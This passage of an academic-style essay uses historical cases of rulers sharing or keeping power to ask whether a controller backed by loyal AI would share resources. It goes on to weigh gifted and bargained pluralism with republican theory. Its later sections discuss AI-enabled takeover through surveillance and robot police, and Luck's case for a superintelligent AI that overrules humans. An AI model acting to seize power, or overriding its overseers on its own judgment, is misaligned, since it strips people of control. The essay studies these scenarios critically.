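The political scientist John Ikenberry explains this behaviour as "strategic restraint". A country that has just won a great war can expect its lead to shrink. If it uses its strength freely, weaker countries will resist it or join its rivals. They will be more willing to follow it if it accepts rules and joint institutions that limit what it can do, and those institutions may keep serving its interests after its lead has gone. According to Talbert's 2019 review of Ikenberry's book *After Victory*, the winners of major wars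 since 1648 did best when they limited their own power in this way.

The alliances also outlasted the Soviet threat that had prompted them. Many scholars expected them to weaken in the 1990s. Ikenberry argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that those scholars had overlooked how strongly institutions bind their members. Their survival is some of the better evidence that a dominant power will keep sharing once it is safer. But the United States still wanted foreign bases, trade and other countries' troops, so it had something to lose by leaving.

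Ikenberry's critics think his account is too neat. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, complained that Ikenberry's book needed more history, and an essay from the Cato Institute argues that people nostalgic for the post-war order leave out much of its brutality. The United States helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, for example, and showed the most restraint towards countries whose help it needed.

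The United States also kept the power to back out of its commitments. The post-war monetary system rested on an American promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold, and in 1971 President Nixon suspended the exchange without consulting his allies. Roland (2003), another reviewer of Ikenberry's book, advised American leaders who resented such commitments to remember that the commitments had made American power durable and acceptable, which is good advice for a country that needs other people's acceptance.

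### An offer to share the bomb

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons, partly because some senior advisers doubted the monopoly would last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a September 1944 memo in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a harder line at first, but came to support cooperation after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets.

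The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It would have given a United Nations agency control of all uranium and of every facility that could help to make a bomb. The agency would have spread its plants across several countries. This would have made the division safer, because if the scheme collapsed, each party would have something on its own soil and no country would be far behind.

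Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic commission, changed the terms before presenting them that June. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the later stages.

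Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of events a "hidden U.S. veto". The Americans could have walked away halfway through, when the Soviets had revealed a great deal and they themselves had given up very little. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, though only the United States had any at the time, and each country would then punish violators under its own laws.

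By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American intelligence and military planners had expected. Together the two countries had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

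The offer is weak evidence of generosity, because leading advisers had warned that the monopoly would be short and the Americans had kept the right to change their minds. It is stronger evidence that recipients may refuse a gift if accepting it makes them vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the March report was a sincere proposal, but the Soviets had no safe way to check.

### Democracy by choice and by mistake

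Democratisation supplies far more cases. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015 and asked whether the rulers had chosen democracy or blundered into it. He counted something as a mistake if another feasible course would have given the regime better odds of surviving. Because scholars disagree about what counts as democratisation, he repeated the exercise with eight definitions:

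| How democracy came about | Average share of episodes | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The rulers chose it | 23% | 14–31% |
| The rulers fell without making a clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| At least one mistake by the rulers contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Even the 23 percent includes many rulers who were under pressure. Treisman tested five motives that scholars have proposed for sharing power: heading off a revolution, persuading citizens to fight, reducing patronage, outvoting a rival faction and ending a long deadlock. In about two-thirds of the deliberate cases, the rulers acted for other reasons, such as foreign occupation or international pressure. Only 6 to 15 percent of all episodes fit one of the five motives and involved no earlier misstep.

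The most common mistake was alienating the army or security services, which contributed to 26 percent of episodes on average. Violence that backfired and mishandled elections each contributed to 22 percent. In 1988 the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite he was certain he would win, and was enraged when he lost. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought Britain wouldn't fight.

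To guard against hindsight bias, Treisman rated his confidence in each judgement and asked an assistant to code 14 of the episodes separately. They agreed on the 12 that involved mistakes. But one part of his method makes deliberate choices look rarer. He classes an episode as a mistake if anyone in the old regime blundered, even if a later ruler chose democracy freely.

In Spain, for example, Francisco Franco boasted that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied" for his dictatorship to continue after his death. He died in 1975, and his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, appointed a prime minister who dismantled the regime. Spain held free elections in 1977. Franco had been wrong to trust his successor, but the people who held power after him gave it up on purpose. The king had his own reason, since he thought the monarchy would survive only with modern political institutions. On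 average, 8 percent of Treisman's episodes involve a leader whom the regime had wrongly trusted to defend it.

### Conceding from strength

Some ruling parties have allowed free elections because they expected to win them. *Conceding and Thriving* (Slater and Wong, 2012) gives Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia as examples. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, had overseen decades of rapid growth when it lifted martial law in 1987. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996 and didn't lose the presidency until 2000. Slater and Wong's later article, *The Strength to Concede* (2013), argues that such parties want above all to keep ruling, and can give up authoritarian methods if they expect to rule without them.

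Slater and Wong think that before a strong party will hold free elections, it also needs a clear sign that its power has begun to decline, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protests or a warning from a foreign patron. Suppose a party has a 95 percent chance of ruling for another decade if it represses its opponents, and an 80 percent chance if it holds free elections. It will choose repression. If a shock lowers its chance under repression to 70 percent while its chance under elections stays at 80, it will choose elections. If it waits until most voters hate it, its chance of winning an election may fall to 20 percent, and it will have a strong reason to keep repressing its opponents.

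How free these choices were is debatable. Inside Story describes the Kuomintang facing growing demands from civil society and Taiwanese nationalists as the Cold War was ending. Slater and Wong reject the view that these Asian democracies merely reflected American power, and insist that their rulers expected to thrive under democracy.

Treisman reads all three cases differently. He lists Taiwan's Lee Teng-hui and Indonesia's B. J. Habibie among the reformers whom a regime promoted by mistake. Angry Kuomintang veterans expelled Lee from the party after his presidency. Treisman counts South Korea as a probable case of rulers conceding to prevent a revolution. Error and fear may therefore explain much of what happened in the best-known examples of conceding from strength.

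South Africa's National Party, which governed for a white minority of about 13 percent, waited longer to share power. In February 1990, after years of unrest, strikes and foreign sanctions, President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. The negotiations gave the losing side some protection by letting any party that won a fifth of the seats in the 1994 election name a deputy president. De Klerk took one of these posts, but the National Party left the government in 1996 and disbanded within a decade. Treisman regards South Africa as the one case that "very probably" fits the theory that elites share power to avert revolution and commit themselves to redistribution.

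### Why elites extended the vote

Scholars have argued most about nineteenth-century Europe, where small electorates repeatedly voted to extend the vote to more people. In Britain, 11.8 percent of men could vote before the Reform Act of 1832, 33 percent after the act of 1867, and all men after 1918.

Acemoglu and Robinson model the vote as a concession to people who might revolt. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first of these reforms. Grey opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots had broken out repeatedly over the previous twenty years. Fear of revolution seems to have prompted reform in other countries too. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all reformed after the revolutions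 of 1848 in France and Germany. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat, and found that European suffrage reforms between 1820 and 1938 fitted this explanation.

Treisman found popular unrest before at least three-quarters of democratisations, but only about 5 percent matched the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Often the protesters overthrew the old rulers, and the new rulers introduced democracy. In other cases the protests had nothing to do with redistribution.

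In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on a threat. They argue that a majority of the elite could gain by admitting more voters. Suppose 100 rich men have the vote and the government has £1,000 to spend. It could build sewers worth £15 to each of them. But 40 swing voters decide elections, so politicians promise them the money instead, at £25 each, and the other 60 get nothing. If the electorate grows to 1,000 with 400 swing voters, the same money gives each swing voter only £2.50, so promising sewers wins more votes. The 60 men gain £15 each from the reform and can outvote the 40 who lose by it.

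British spending gives this some support. Local governments accounted for 17 percent of public spending in 1790 and 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Disease had cut life expectancy in large provincial cities to 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, which would be surprising if the elite had extended the vote to buy off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have contributed.

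In *Democratizing from Within*, Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) think better services were a result of the wider vote and not the reason for it. They used 300 votes in the House of Commons between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each member wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s on, Liberals favoured a share more than 50 percentage points higher than Conservatives did, presumably because Liberals expected new voters to support them. Members for very unequal constituencies favoured a share 10 to 20 points lower than members for very equal ones. Many Conservatives accepted votes for all men only during the First World War, which probably made it harder to exclude people the country was asking to fight.

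The proposed motives for extending the vote include party advantage, the need for sewers and the need for soldiers. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the reformers of 1832 mainly wanted to constrain the executive. These motives differ, but in every account the people who extended the vote either feared those who gained it or had a use for them.

### Grants that rulers took back

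In 1875 the Ottoman reformer Midhat Pasha complained that the palace was using up the state's money, and called for a national assembly to control its spending. In December 1876 a new sultan, Abdülhamid II, enacted a constitution that created a parliament. Within about 14 months he had banished Midhat, dismissed the parliament and suspended the constitution. It stayed suspended until 1908, when rebellious army officers forced him to restore it.

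France's 1848 revolution gave all men the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson note that an 1850 law took it away from 2.8 million of them. Louis Napoleon restored it when he seized power in 1851, then managed elections so closely that it gave voters little power.

Democratisations that rulers chose deliberately don't appear to last longer than those that resulted from their mistakes. Mistakes contributed to 77 percent of the democratisations that Treisman classed as permanent, slightly more than their share of the whole set. This is possibly because a ruler who made a concession on purpose may still command the army and be able to reverse it, unlike one who has lost power by mistake.

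### How many gave without pressure

The main cases compare as follows:

| Giver | Main pressure to give | Could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Sulla, 79 BC | None that Appian could see | Perhaps, by raising an army again |
| Diocletian, 305 | Illness and distant frontiers | Perhaps, but he refused an invitation to return in 308 |
| Washington, 1783 and 1797 | Little, though Congress and the states could have resisted him | Hardly |
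| United States, alliances | The Soviet Union | Yes, by withdrawing |
| United States, atomic weapons | Warnings that the monopoly would be short | Yes, in the early stages |
| Abdülhamid II, 1876 | Reformers who had deposed two sultans that year | Yes, and he did |
| Taiwan's Kuomintang, from 1987 | Protests and weaker election results | Less and less easily |
| South Africa's National Party, 1990–94 | Unrest, strikes and sanctions | No, once the majority governed |
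| King of Bhutan, 2005–08 | Little at home | Perhaps, with the army's help |

Sulla, Washington and the king of Bhutan come closest to giving up power without pressure. But Washington never had anything like a controller's power, and Sulla had killed many of the people who might have wanted a share. Bhutan is the remaining case, and it had under a million people and depended on India for much of its security. Each of the nine had domestic or foreign rivals.

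Lists like this also exaggerate how often rulers share, because a ruler who keeps everything creates no event for historians to explain. Treisman studied only countries that democratised, so his 23 percent is a share of transitions and does not measure what share of autocrats give up power. If 2 percent of autocracies democratised each year and 23 percent of those transitions were deliberate, fewer than one autocrat in 200 would choose democracy in a given year.

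That rate comes from rulers who had wars, strikes and rivals to worry about, so a controller's could be far lower. If it were the same, the chance of sharing would reach 37 percent over a century, and an ageless controller would probably share eventually. Slater and Wong's three main examples are also biased towards sharing, because they chose parties that had done well out of conceding. Malaysia's ruling party, which they thought had missed its best chance to concede in 1998, stayed in power for another 20 years before it lost an election.

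### What AI enforcement would change

These dominant powers all relied on other people. Sulla needed legions, Diocletian needed generals, and South Africa's government needed black miners and foreign lenders. The United States needed allies with armies near the Soviet border. A controller with loyal AI would not need soldiers, workers, taxpayers or allies.

AI would weaken each of the proposed reasons for extending the vote, whichever explains the historical cases. Basu and colleagues model an elite that weighs what it would lose by including people against what it would lose by excluding them. It loses more from exclusion when the excluded are well organised, and less when it has better technology for keeping them out. AI surveillance could break up opposition groups early, and robot police could cheaply control whatever remained. The controller wouldn't have to extend the vote to fill an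 army. Nor would it need a larger electorate to hold politicians to account for building sewers, because it could order its AIs to build them.

AI would make rulers' mistakes rarer too. A ruler who insulted army officers wouldn't provoke a mutiny if the soldiers were robots, and a controller without foreign rivals couldn't lose a war. It also wouldn't need to hold an election it might lose. If a mistake by the rulers helped bring about three-quarters of past democratisations, a technology that prevented most such mistakes would remove the most common route to shared power. A controller could still choose an unexpectedly generous successor, as Franco did, but the successor would take power only if the controller died or retired.

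Slater and Wong's argument applies only in part. A controller would be even more confident than the Kuomintang that it could share power and still keep what it cared about, but it would see no sign that its power was declining. If it is almost certain to stay in power by refusing to share it, no election can offer better odds. Its advantage might also be worth more than the American monopoly on the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful.

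Security could also make a ruler more willing to give. Many autocrats hold on to power because they expect prison or death if they lose it. Pinochet spent the years after his defeat negotiating protections for the military, and de Klerk's party wanted guaranteed seats in the cabinet. A controller with loyal AI guards could hand over most of its galaxies and still be safe. No ruler in history has been that secure, so history can't be used to refute Herd's view that secure rulers would become generous. But there is historical reason to ask who would benefit from their generosity. Bhutan's king gave his subjects a legal way to remove his successors, but only after his government had driven out many of those who might have opposed him.

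## Pluralism given and pluralism won by bargaining

Two worlds could divide 100 galaxies in the same way, with ten going to the homesteaders, 67.5 to the hedonists and 22.5 to the worshippers. Under *gifted pluralism*, a controller chose this division and could still undo it. Under *bargained pluralism*, each group was strong enough to insist on its share and helps to stop the others from taking more.

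On any given day, both worlds contain the same societies, happiness and temples, and each group scores the same by Ord's measure. One division might last longer than the other, but suppose the risk is equal, with a 0.1 percent chance each year that the controller revokes the gift in one world and the same chance that the bargain collapses in the other. If one world is still better, the reason must be how the people in it relate to each other.

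### Why a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive the "republican" idea, which goes back to ancient Rome, that being free means having no master. His argument, applied to a controller, looks like this:

1. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree.
2. The slave is unfree because the master could interfere at will, whether or not he does.
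3. A controller that can revoke shares could interfere at will with the people who hold them.
4. Therefore, the recipients are unfree, however generous the controller is.

The usual alternative to the first premise is that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an awkward consequence of this view. If a slave gradually learned to keep his master in a good mood, and the master interfered less as a result, the slave would become freer, although he had only become better at pleasing his master.

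The second premise comes from Pettit's definition of *domination*. In the 1996 version that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere "with impunity and at will" in some of the other's choices. Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the American colonies in 1769. Britain governed them lightly, but if it had the power to make the colonists pay one penny, it also had the power to make them pay their last. A galaxy under a tolerant controller would be in much the same position.

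The third premise would be false if something reliably restrained the controller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks that without "external checks", domination persists even when the powerful have good intentions, unless they have a psychological block as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis. Neither a promise nor a constitution that the controller can amend is an external check.

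### Whether only the risk matters

An old objection, perhaps first made by William Paley in 1785, is that freedom from domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. If so, two worlds with the same 0.1 percent risk of interference are equally free. Pettit replies that people can become safer either by making their master kinder or by reducing his power over them, and that only the second makes them freer. This shows that the two ideas differ, but not why the difference matters when the risks are equal.

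Whether pluralism is given or won by bargaining might matter, for one reason, because the risk of losing a given share can depend on what the recipients do. Suppose the worshippers' yearly risk of losing their galaxies is 0.1 percent if they praise the controller and 5 percent if they criticise it. Their chance of keeping the galaxies for a century is then 90 percent if they praise it and less than 1 percent if they criticise it, so their share looks safe only because they avoid criticising the controller.

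But Pettit's opponents can accept this. As Carter and Shnayderman point out, liberals also care about interference that would happen if people acted differently. They can say that the worshippers aren't free to both criticise the controller and keep their galaxies.

To test Pettit's claim, we therefore need a controller that would be equally unlikely to revoke the gift whatever the recipients said or did. The only remaining difference is then one of status. Pettit thinks that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, whereas the worshippers would know that they lived in their galaxies by permission. Many people would find this demeaning even if they never lost anything by it, so it seems reasonable to give it some weight.

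It probably shouldn't outweigh a large difference in safety. If the bargained world had a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing into war, its division would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 90 percent for the division given by a single controller. Most people would presumably put up with a very safe controller to avoid that risk.

### Domination among equals

Bargained pluralism might not free everyone from domination either. The hedonists and homesteaders could join forces and take the worshippers' galaxies. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem. Some group of other people could always stop any given person from doing what they want. If that possibility counts as domination, everybody is always dominated and there is little point in complaining about it.

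Simpson (2017) made a similar point against Pettit in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Citizens have to be strong enough together to resist their government, or it will dominate them, but then they are also strong enough to dominate any one citizen. Lovett and Pettit replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Lovett has since distinguished groups that could conceivably act together from "latent teams" that are ready to. The students in a classroom could drive out their professor, but they are not a latent team, because no student expects the others to join in. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners are a latent team, because they can expect each other and the staff to help remove him.

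This distinction is bad for the weakest party to a bargain. To enforce the division, the groups must be ready to act together against anyone who breaks it. If the hedonists and homesteaders run a joint fleet for this purpose, the worshippers already face a coalition that could turn on them. The worshippers are too weak to protect themselves, so their safety depends entirely on a shared norm, everyone's expectation that the fleet will punish only real violations.

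Equal strength may not solve the problem. Andreas Schmidt argues that two evenly matched gunslingers, each able to kill the other at any moment, dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that each depends on the other's will but neither is a master, because domination is a matter of unequal status. If MacRae is right, two blocs with equal fleets would not dominate each other either, but both would still have good reason to be afraid.

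### If the controller disarms, dies or binds itself

Pettit's definition concerns what people can do to each other now, so it doesn't matter how a division began. Suppose the controller gives every group galaxies it can defend, then irrevocably destroys its own fleet. The controller can no longer interfere with anyone, so the recipients are as free of it as if they had won their shares by bargaining. The argument about domination therefore applies only to revocable gifts.

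The controller's death would free the recipients only if nobody inherited its power. Even if it left no heir, its AIs might go on enforcing its rules forever, and republican theorists disagree about whether such power is arbitrary. Lovett thinks power isn't arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably control it, so the dead controller's constitution could pass his test.

Pettit thinks a power dominates the people subject to it unless they control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse when she begs for a drink, but he doesn't dominate her because he is following her own instructions. The dead controller's AIs would be following the controller's instructions, so they would pass Pettit's test only if the recipients had a real say over the rules.

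A controller that bound itself with an AI enforcer might replace one master with another. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be like the pets of a kind owner. The AI might consult them before it acted, but the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

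Sparrow also considers an AI that would never want to harm people. He thinks it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them, and he questions whether a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent. Lacking agency might be an advantage in an enforcer. Pettit and Lovett think that only agents can dominate, so on their view an enforcer with no will of its own would constrain people without dominating them. But it also couldn't notice if the rules it enforced were a mistake.

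Republicans usually try to fix a dominating institution by reforming it, as when legislators change a central bank's mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that there is nothing to reform when an AI's power comes from being far more capable than the people overseeing it. The bargained world could have the same problem. If each group relied on superintelligent AIs to watch the others, its own AIs would dominate it.

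Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* that some domination may be worth accepting. Luck imagines decadent future humans who decide to attack every alien civilisation that might rival them. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while a friendly AI with more freedom would stop them. The second AI dominates humanity, but the future is better with it. Luck adds that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also says that we let parents dominate their children because good care requires it.

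This is a fairly good argument for giving an enforcer the power to stop extreme cruelty. It is a weaker argument for letting a controller keep that power, because it assumes an agent that interferes only for the right reasons. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly AI would do that.

### When a gift could be fairer

Bargaining favours people who can do well without a deal, or who can make things worse for everybody else. John Rawls discussed this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using an example from Richard Braithwaite. Two musicians live next door to each other, and each spoils the other's playing. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Luke therefore has more to fear if talks break down, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew roughly three evenings in every five. Rawls denied that "to each according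 to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all.

The effect can be large. If the hedonists and worshippers divide 100 galaxies by Nash's rule, they get:

| If the talks fail | Hedonists | Worshippers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group gets anything | 50 | 50 |
| The hedonists can hold 45 galaxies and the worshippers five | 70 | 30 |
| The same, but the hedonists also desecrate shrines, which the worshippers consider as bad as losing 25 galaxies | 82.5 | 17.5 |

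The hedonists gain the last 12.5 galaxies just by being willing to do something that brings them no happiness. A controller could ignore both their strength and their threats and give each group 50.

Some beings can't make threats. Forethought notes that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Many mistreated groups have improved their position by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do any of this. Digital minds designed never to complain would be in the same position, and those who will never exist can't complain that nobody created them. In a bargain, these beings depend on someone with power caring about them, whereas a controller could simply give them what they need.

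However, a controller may not notice these gains or may not care about them. Suppose one person in 20 cares about digital minds, and protecting them would take 1 percent of all resources. A randomly chosen controller would have a 5 percent chance of protecting them. If millions of people held equal shares instead, those who cared would own about 5 percent of everything and could protect all the digital minds with about a fifth of what they owned. Even if protection took 20 percent of all resources, they could protect a quarter of the digital minds by using everything they owned. That is still five times as many as the controller would protect on average.

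The bargained world loses some of this advantage if it has few bargainers. With only ten, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one cares about digital minds. Others could also extort the people who care. Pluralism given by a controller is therefore fairer to the powerless if the controller is unusually compassionate or the bargainers are unusually ruthless, but we can't assume either.

A controller could also use its power to make bargaining fairer. Rawls complained that solutions like Braithwaite's lacked a morally acceptable starting point. A controller could supply one by giving everybody equal shares, appointing trustees for those who can't speak for themselves and setting up a body to prevent threats. It could then disarm and let the others bargain.

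### A truce or a shared principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished two ways in which people with different values can live together. A *modus vivendi* is like a treaty between two hostile states. Each side keeps the treaty because breaking it is against its interests, but would pursue its own aims at the other's expense if the balance of power changed. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions or philosophies each find moral reasons in their own view to accept the same political principles. They would keep to those principles even if they became strong enough to ignore them. Rawls thought that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could have had only a modus vivendi, since both believed that rulers should suppress heresy.

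If the balance of power keeps changing, a division supported by consensus is much more stable than one that depends on power alone. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance each century that some group becomes strong enough to profit by breaking the division. If such a group always does so, the division has about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting ten centuries. If four out of five such groups would respect it on principle, the chance is about 35 percent.

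Pluralism won by bargaining will probably begin as a modus vivendi, a truce between parties who can't overpower each other. Pluralism given by a single controller can't be a truce of this kind, because the controller is always strong enough to break it, so it lasts only if the controller sincerely wants it to. That sincerity could make it more stable than a truce while that controller rules, but it gives the recipients no protection from a successor who feels differently.

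People may also be less likely to feel allegiance to pluralism that a controller gives them than to pluralism they won by bargaining. Rawls hoped that people who lived under fair institutions would come to support them, so that a truce could become a consensus. This can happen even when outsiders impose the institutions. Forethought mentions that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values under foreign occupation after the Second World War. But the occupiers handed most government back within a decade, so people were supporting institutions they could change. People who could not change a controller's rules might be grateful to the controller without ever thinking of the rules as their own.

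People may also need to keep dealing with each other to reach a consensus. Goldstein and Salib argue that liberal societies make moral progress because it is hard to live in isolation. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his ideas may die there, but if he goes out to preach, someone else may persuade him. Isolation seems easier for groups that own whole galaxies, since each could live comfortably for billions of years without hearing from its neighbours. They might never reach a consensus, though they would also have less to fight about.

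### Whether a good division could excuse a seizure

Suppose a controller took power illegally and then divided everything well. If only results matter, the seizure was bad only because of its effects, such as deaths. MacAskill leaves room for a stricter view in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where he counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome. Someone could then say that no future is close to the best if a dictator, even a benevolent one, seized power to bring it about.

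Seizing power may be hard to justify by its results anyway. In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a small group with good morals has a 20 percent chance of taking over and achieving half of all possible value. Liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 percent of it. If a failed takeover achieves nothing, an attempt achieves 10 percent on average. The group would need a 90 percent chance of success to match the liberal institutions. It would also probably overestimate both its chances and its morals.

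After someone has taken over, dividing the resources can still be the right thing to do, but it does not excuse the takeover. A thief who returns stolen money is not being generous. Similarly, people who owned land and factories before the seizure could demand them back as a right, and the controller would not be entitled to attach self-serving conditions. Distant galaxies are different because nobody owned them, but the controller still took away everyone else's say in what happens to them.

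Treating a good division as an excuse for seizing power is also dangerous, because it would tempt more people to seize it, including many who wrongly believed that they would share it.

### What the recipients' consent is worth

A controller might claim that its rule is legitimate because every recipient agreed to it. David Hume answered a similar claim in 1748, arguing that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century labour republicans made much the same complaint about factory work, because workers without land or tools might be free to choose a boss but were not free to do without one.

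Consent still shows that people prefer an offer to whatever they would get by refusing. If the worshippers would otherwise get nothing, they might accept a single galaxy under humiliating rules, so their agreement reveals very little. But if they already have 20 secure galaxies, which they will keep whatever they decide, and they sign a common constitution, they must think they will be at least as well off under it as they would be on their own with those galaxies. A controller who wanted meaningful consent could therefore hand over the shares first and then ask for agreement. Victoria and Paul's deal was also meaningful because either could refuse and carry on as before.

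Animals and future people can't consent to any division. A bargained division may not have everyone else's meaningful consent either, because a weak group may have no better choice than to accept what stronger groups offer.

### Viatopia and liberal institutions

Some writers have tried to describe how people with different values should share the future without first deciding whose values are right. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill, its author, compares this to a teenager getting a good education before knowing what to do in life. He rejects designing a utopia, because most past utopias look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once.

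Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests similar goods for a whole society, such as material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to gain from trade. A viatopia would also keep many options open and be hard to overturn. One possible version is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone can leave and nobody can impose their ideal on others. A controller could set up something like this, but it would be easy to overturn if the controller kept the power to revoke it.

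MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as having an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In Forethought's model with equally common bodhisattvas and rivals, a million random powerholders achieve half of the possible value. If the best feasible outcome would achieve all of it, giving power to a million random people would just meet MacAskill's threshold. A 10 percent chance that the controller would soon take everything back would lower the expected value to 45 percent, below the threshold.

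Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on markets and democratic government. They imagine a federation of countless planets, some governing themselves with little outside input, with looser rules at the levels of government that cover more territory. Voting, legislatures and individual rights would help groups with different values to compromise. This future has no particular target. Liberal institutions might achieve only a tenth of the possible value, but Goldstein and Salib would still favour them if nothing else would do better.

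They worry that someone aiming for a viatopia might support the takeover, despite its 20 percent chance of success, because only the takeover could achieve half of all possible value. MacAskill's definition doesn't imply this, since it describes a kind of society without requiring anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it. Until the takeover succeeds, its expected value is 10 percent of all possible value, much further from the threshold than the liberal society's 45 percent.

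The two approaches differ more over a wise controller that keeps everything while it works out what to do. If the controller is likely enough to reach a near-best future, its society could meet MacAskill's formal definition, although he also wants collective deliberation. Goldstein and Salib want people to be able to vote out whoever governs them. They would let an AI that had reflected for the equivalent of millions of years argue publicly for its conclusions but not impose them, so people might reject the right answer.

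Goldstein and Salib defend this by arguing that liberal institutions will produce better results on average, and that nobody can plan on getting a perfect AI ruler. If such a ruler could be guaranteed, their argument would be much weaker, but Pettit's would not, because people would still have a master.
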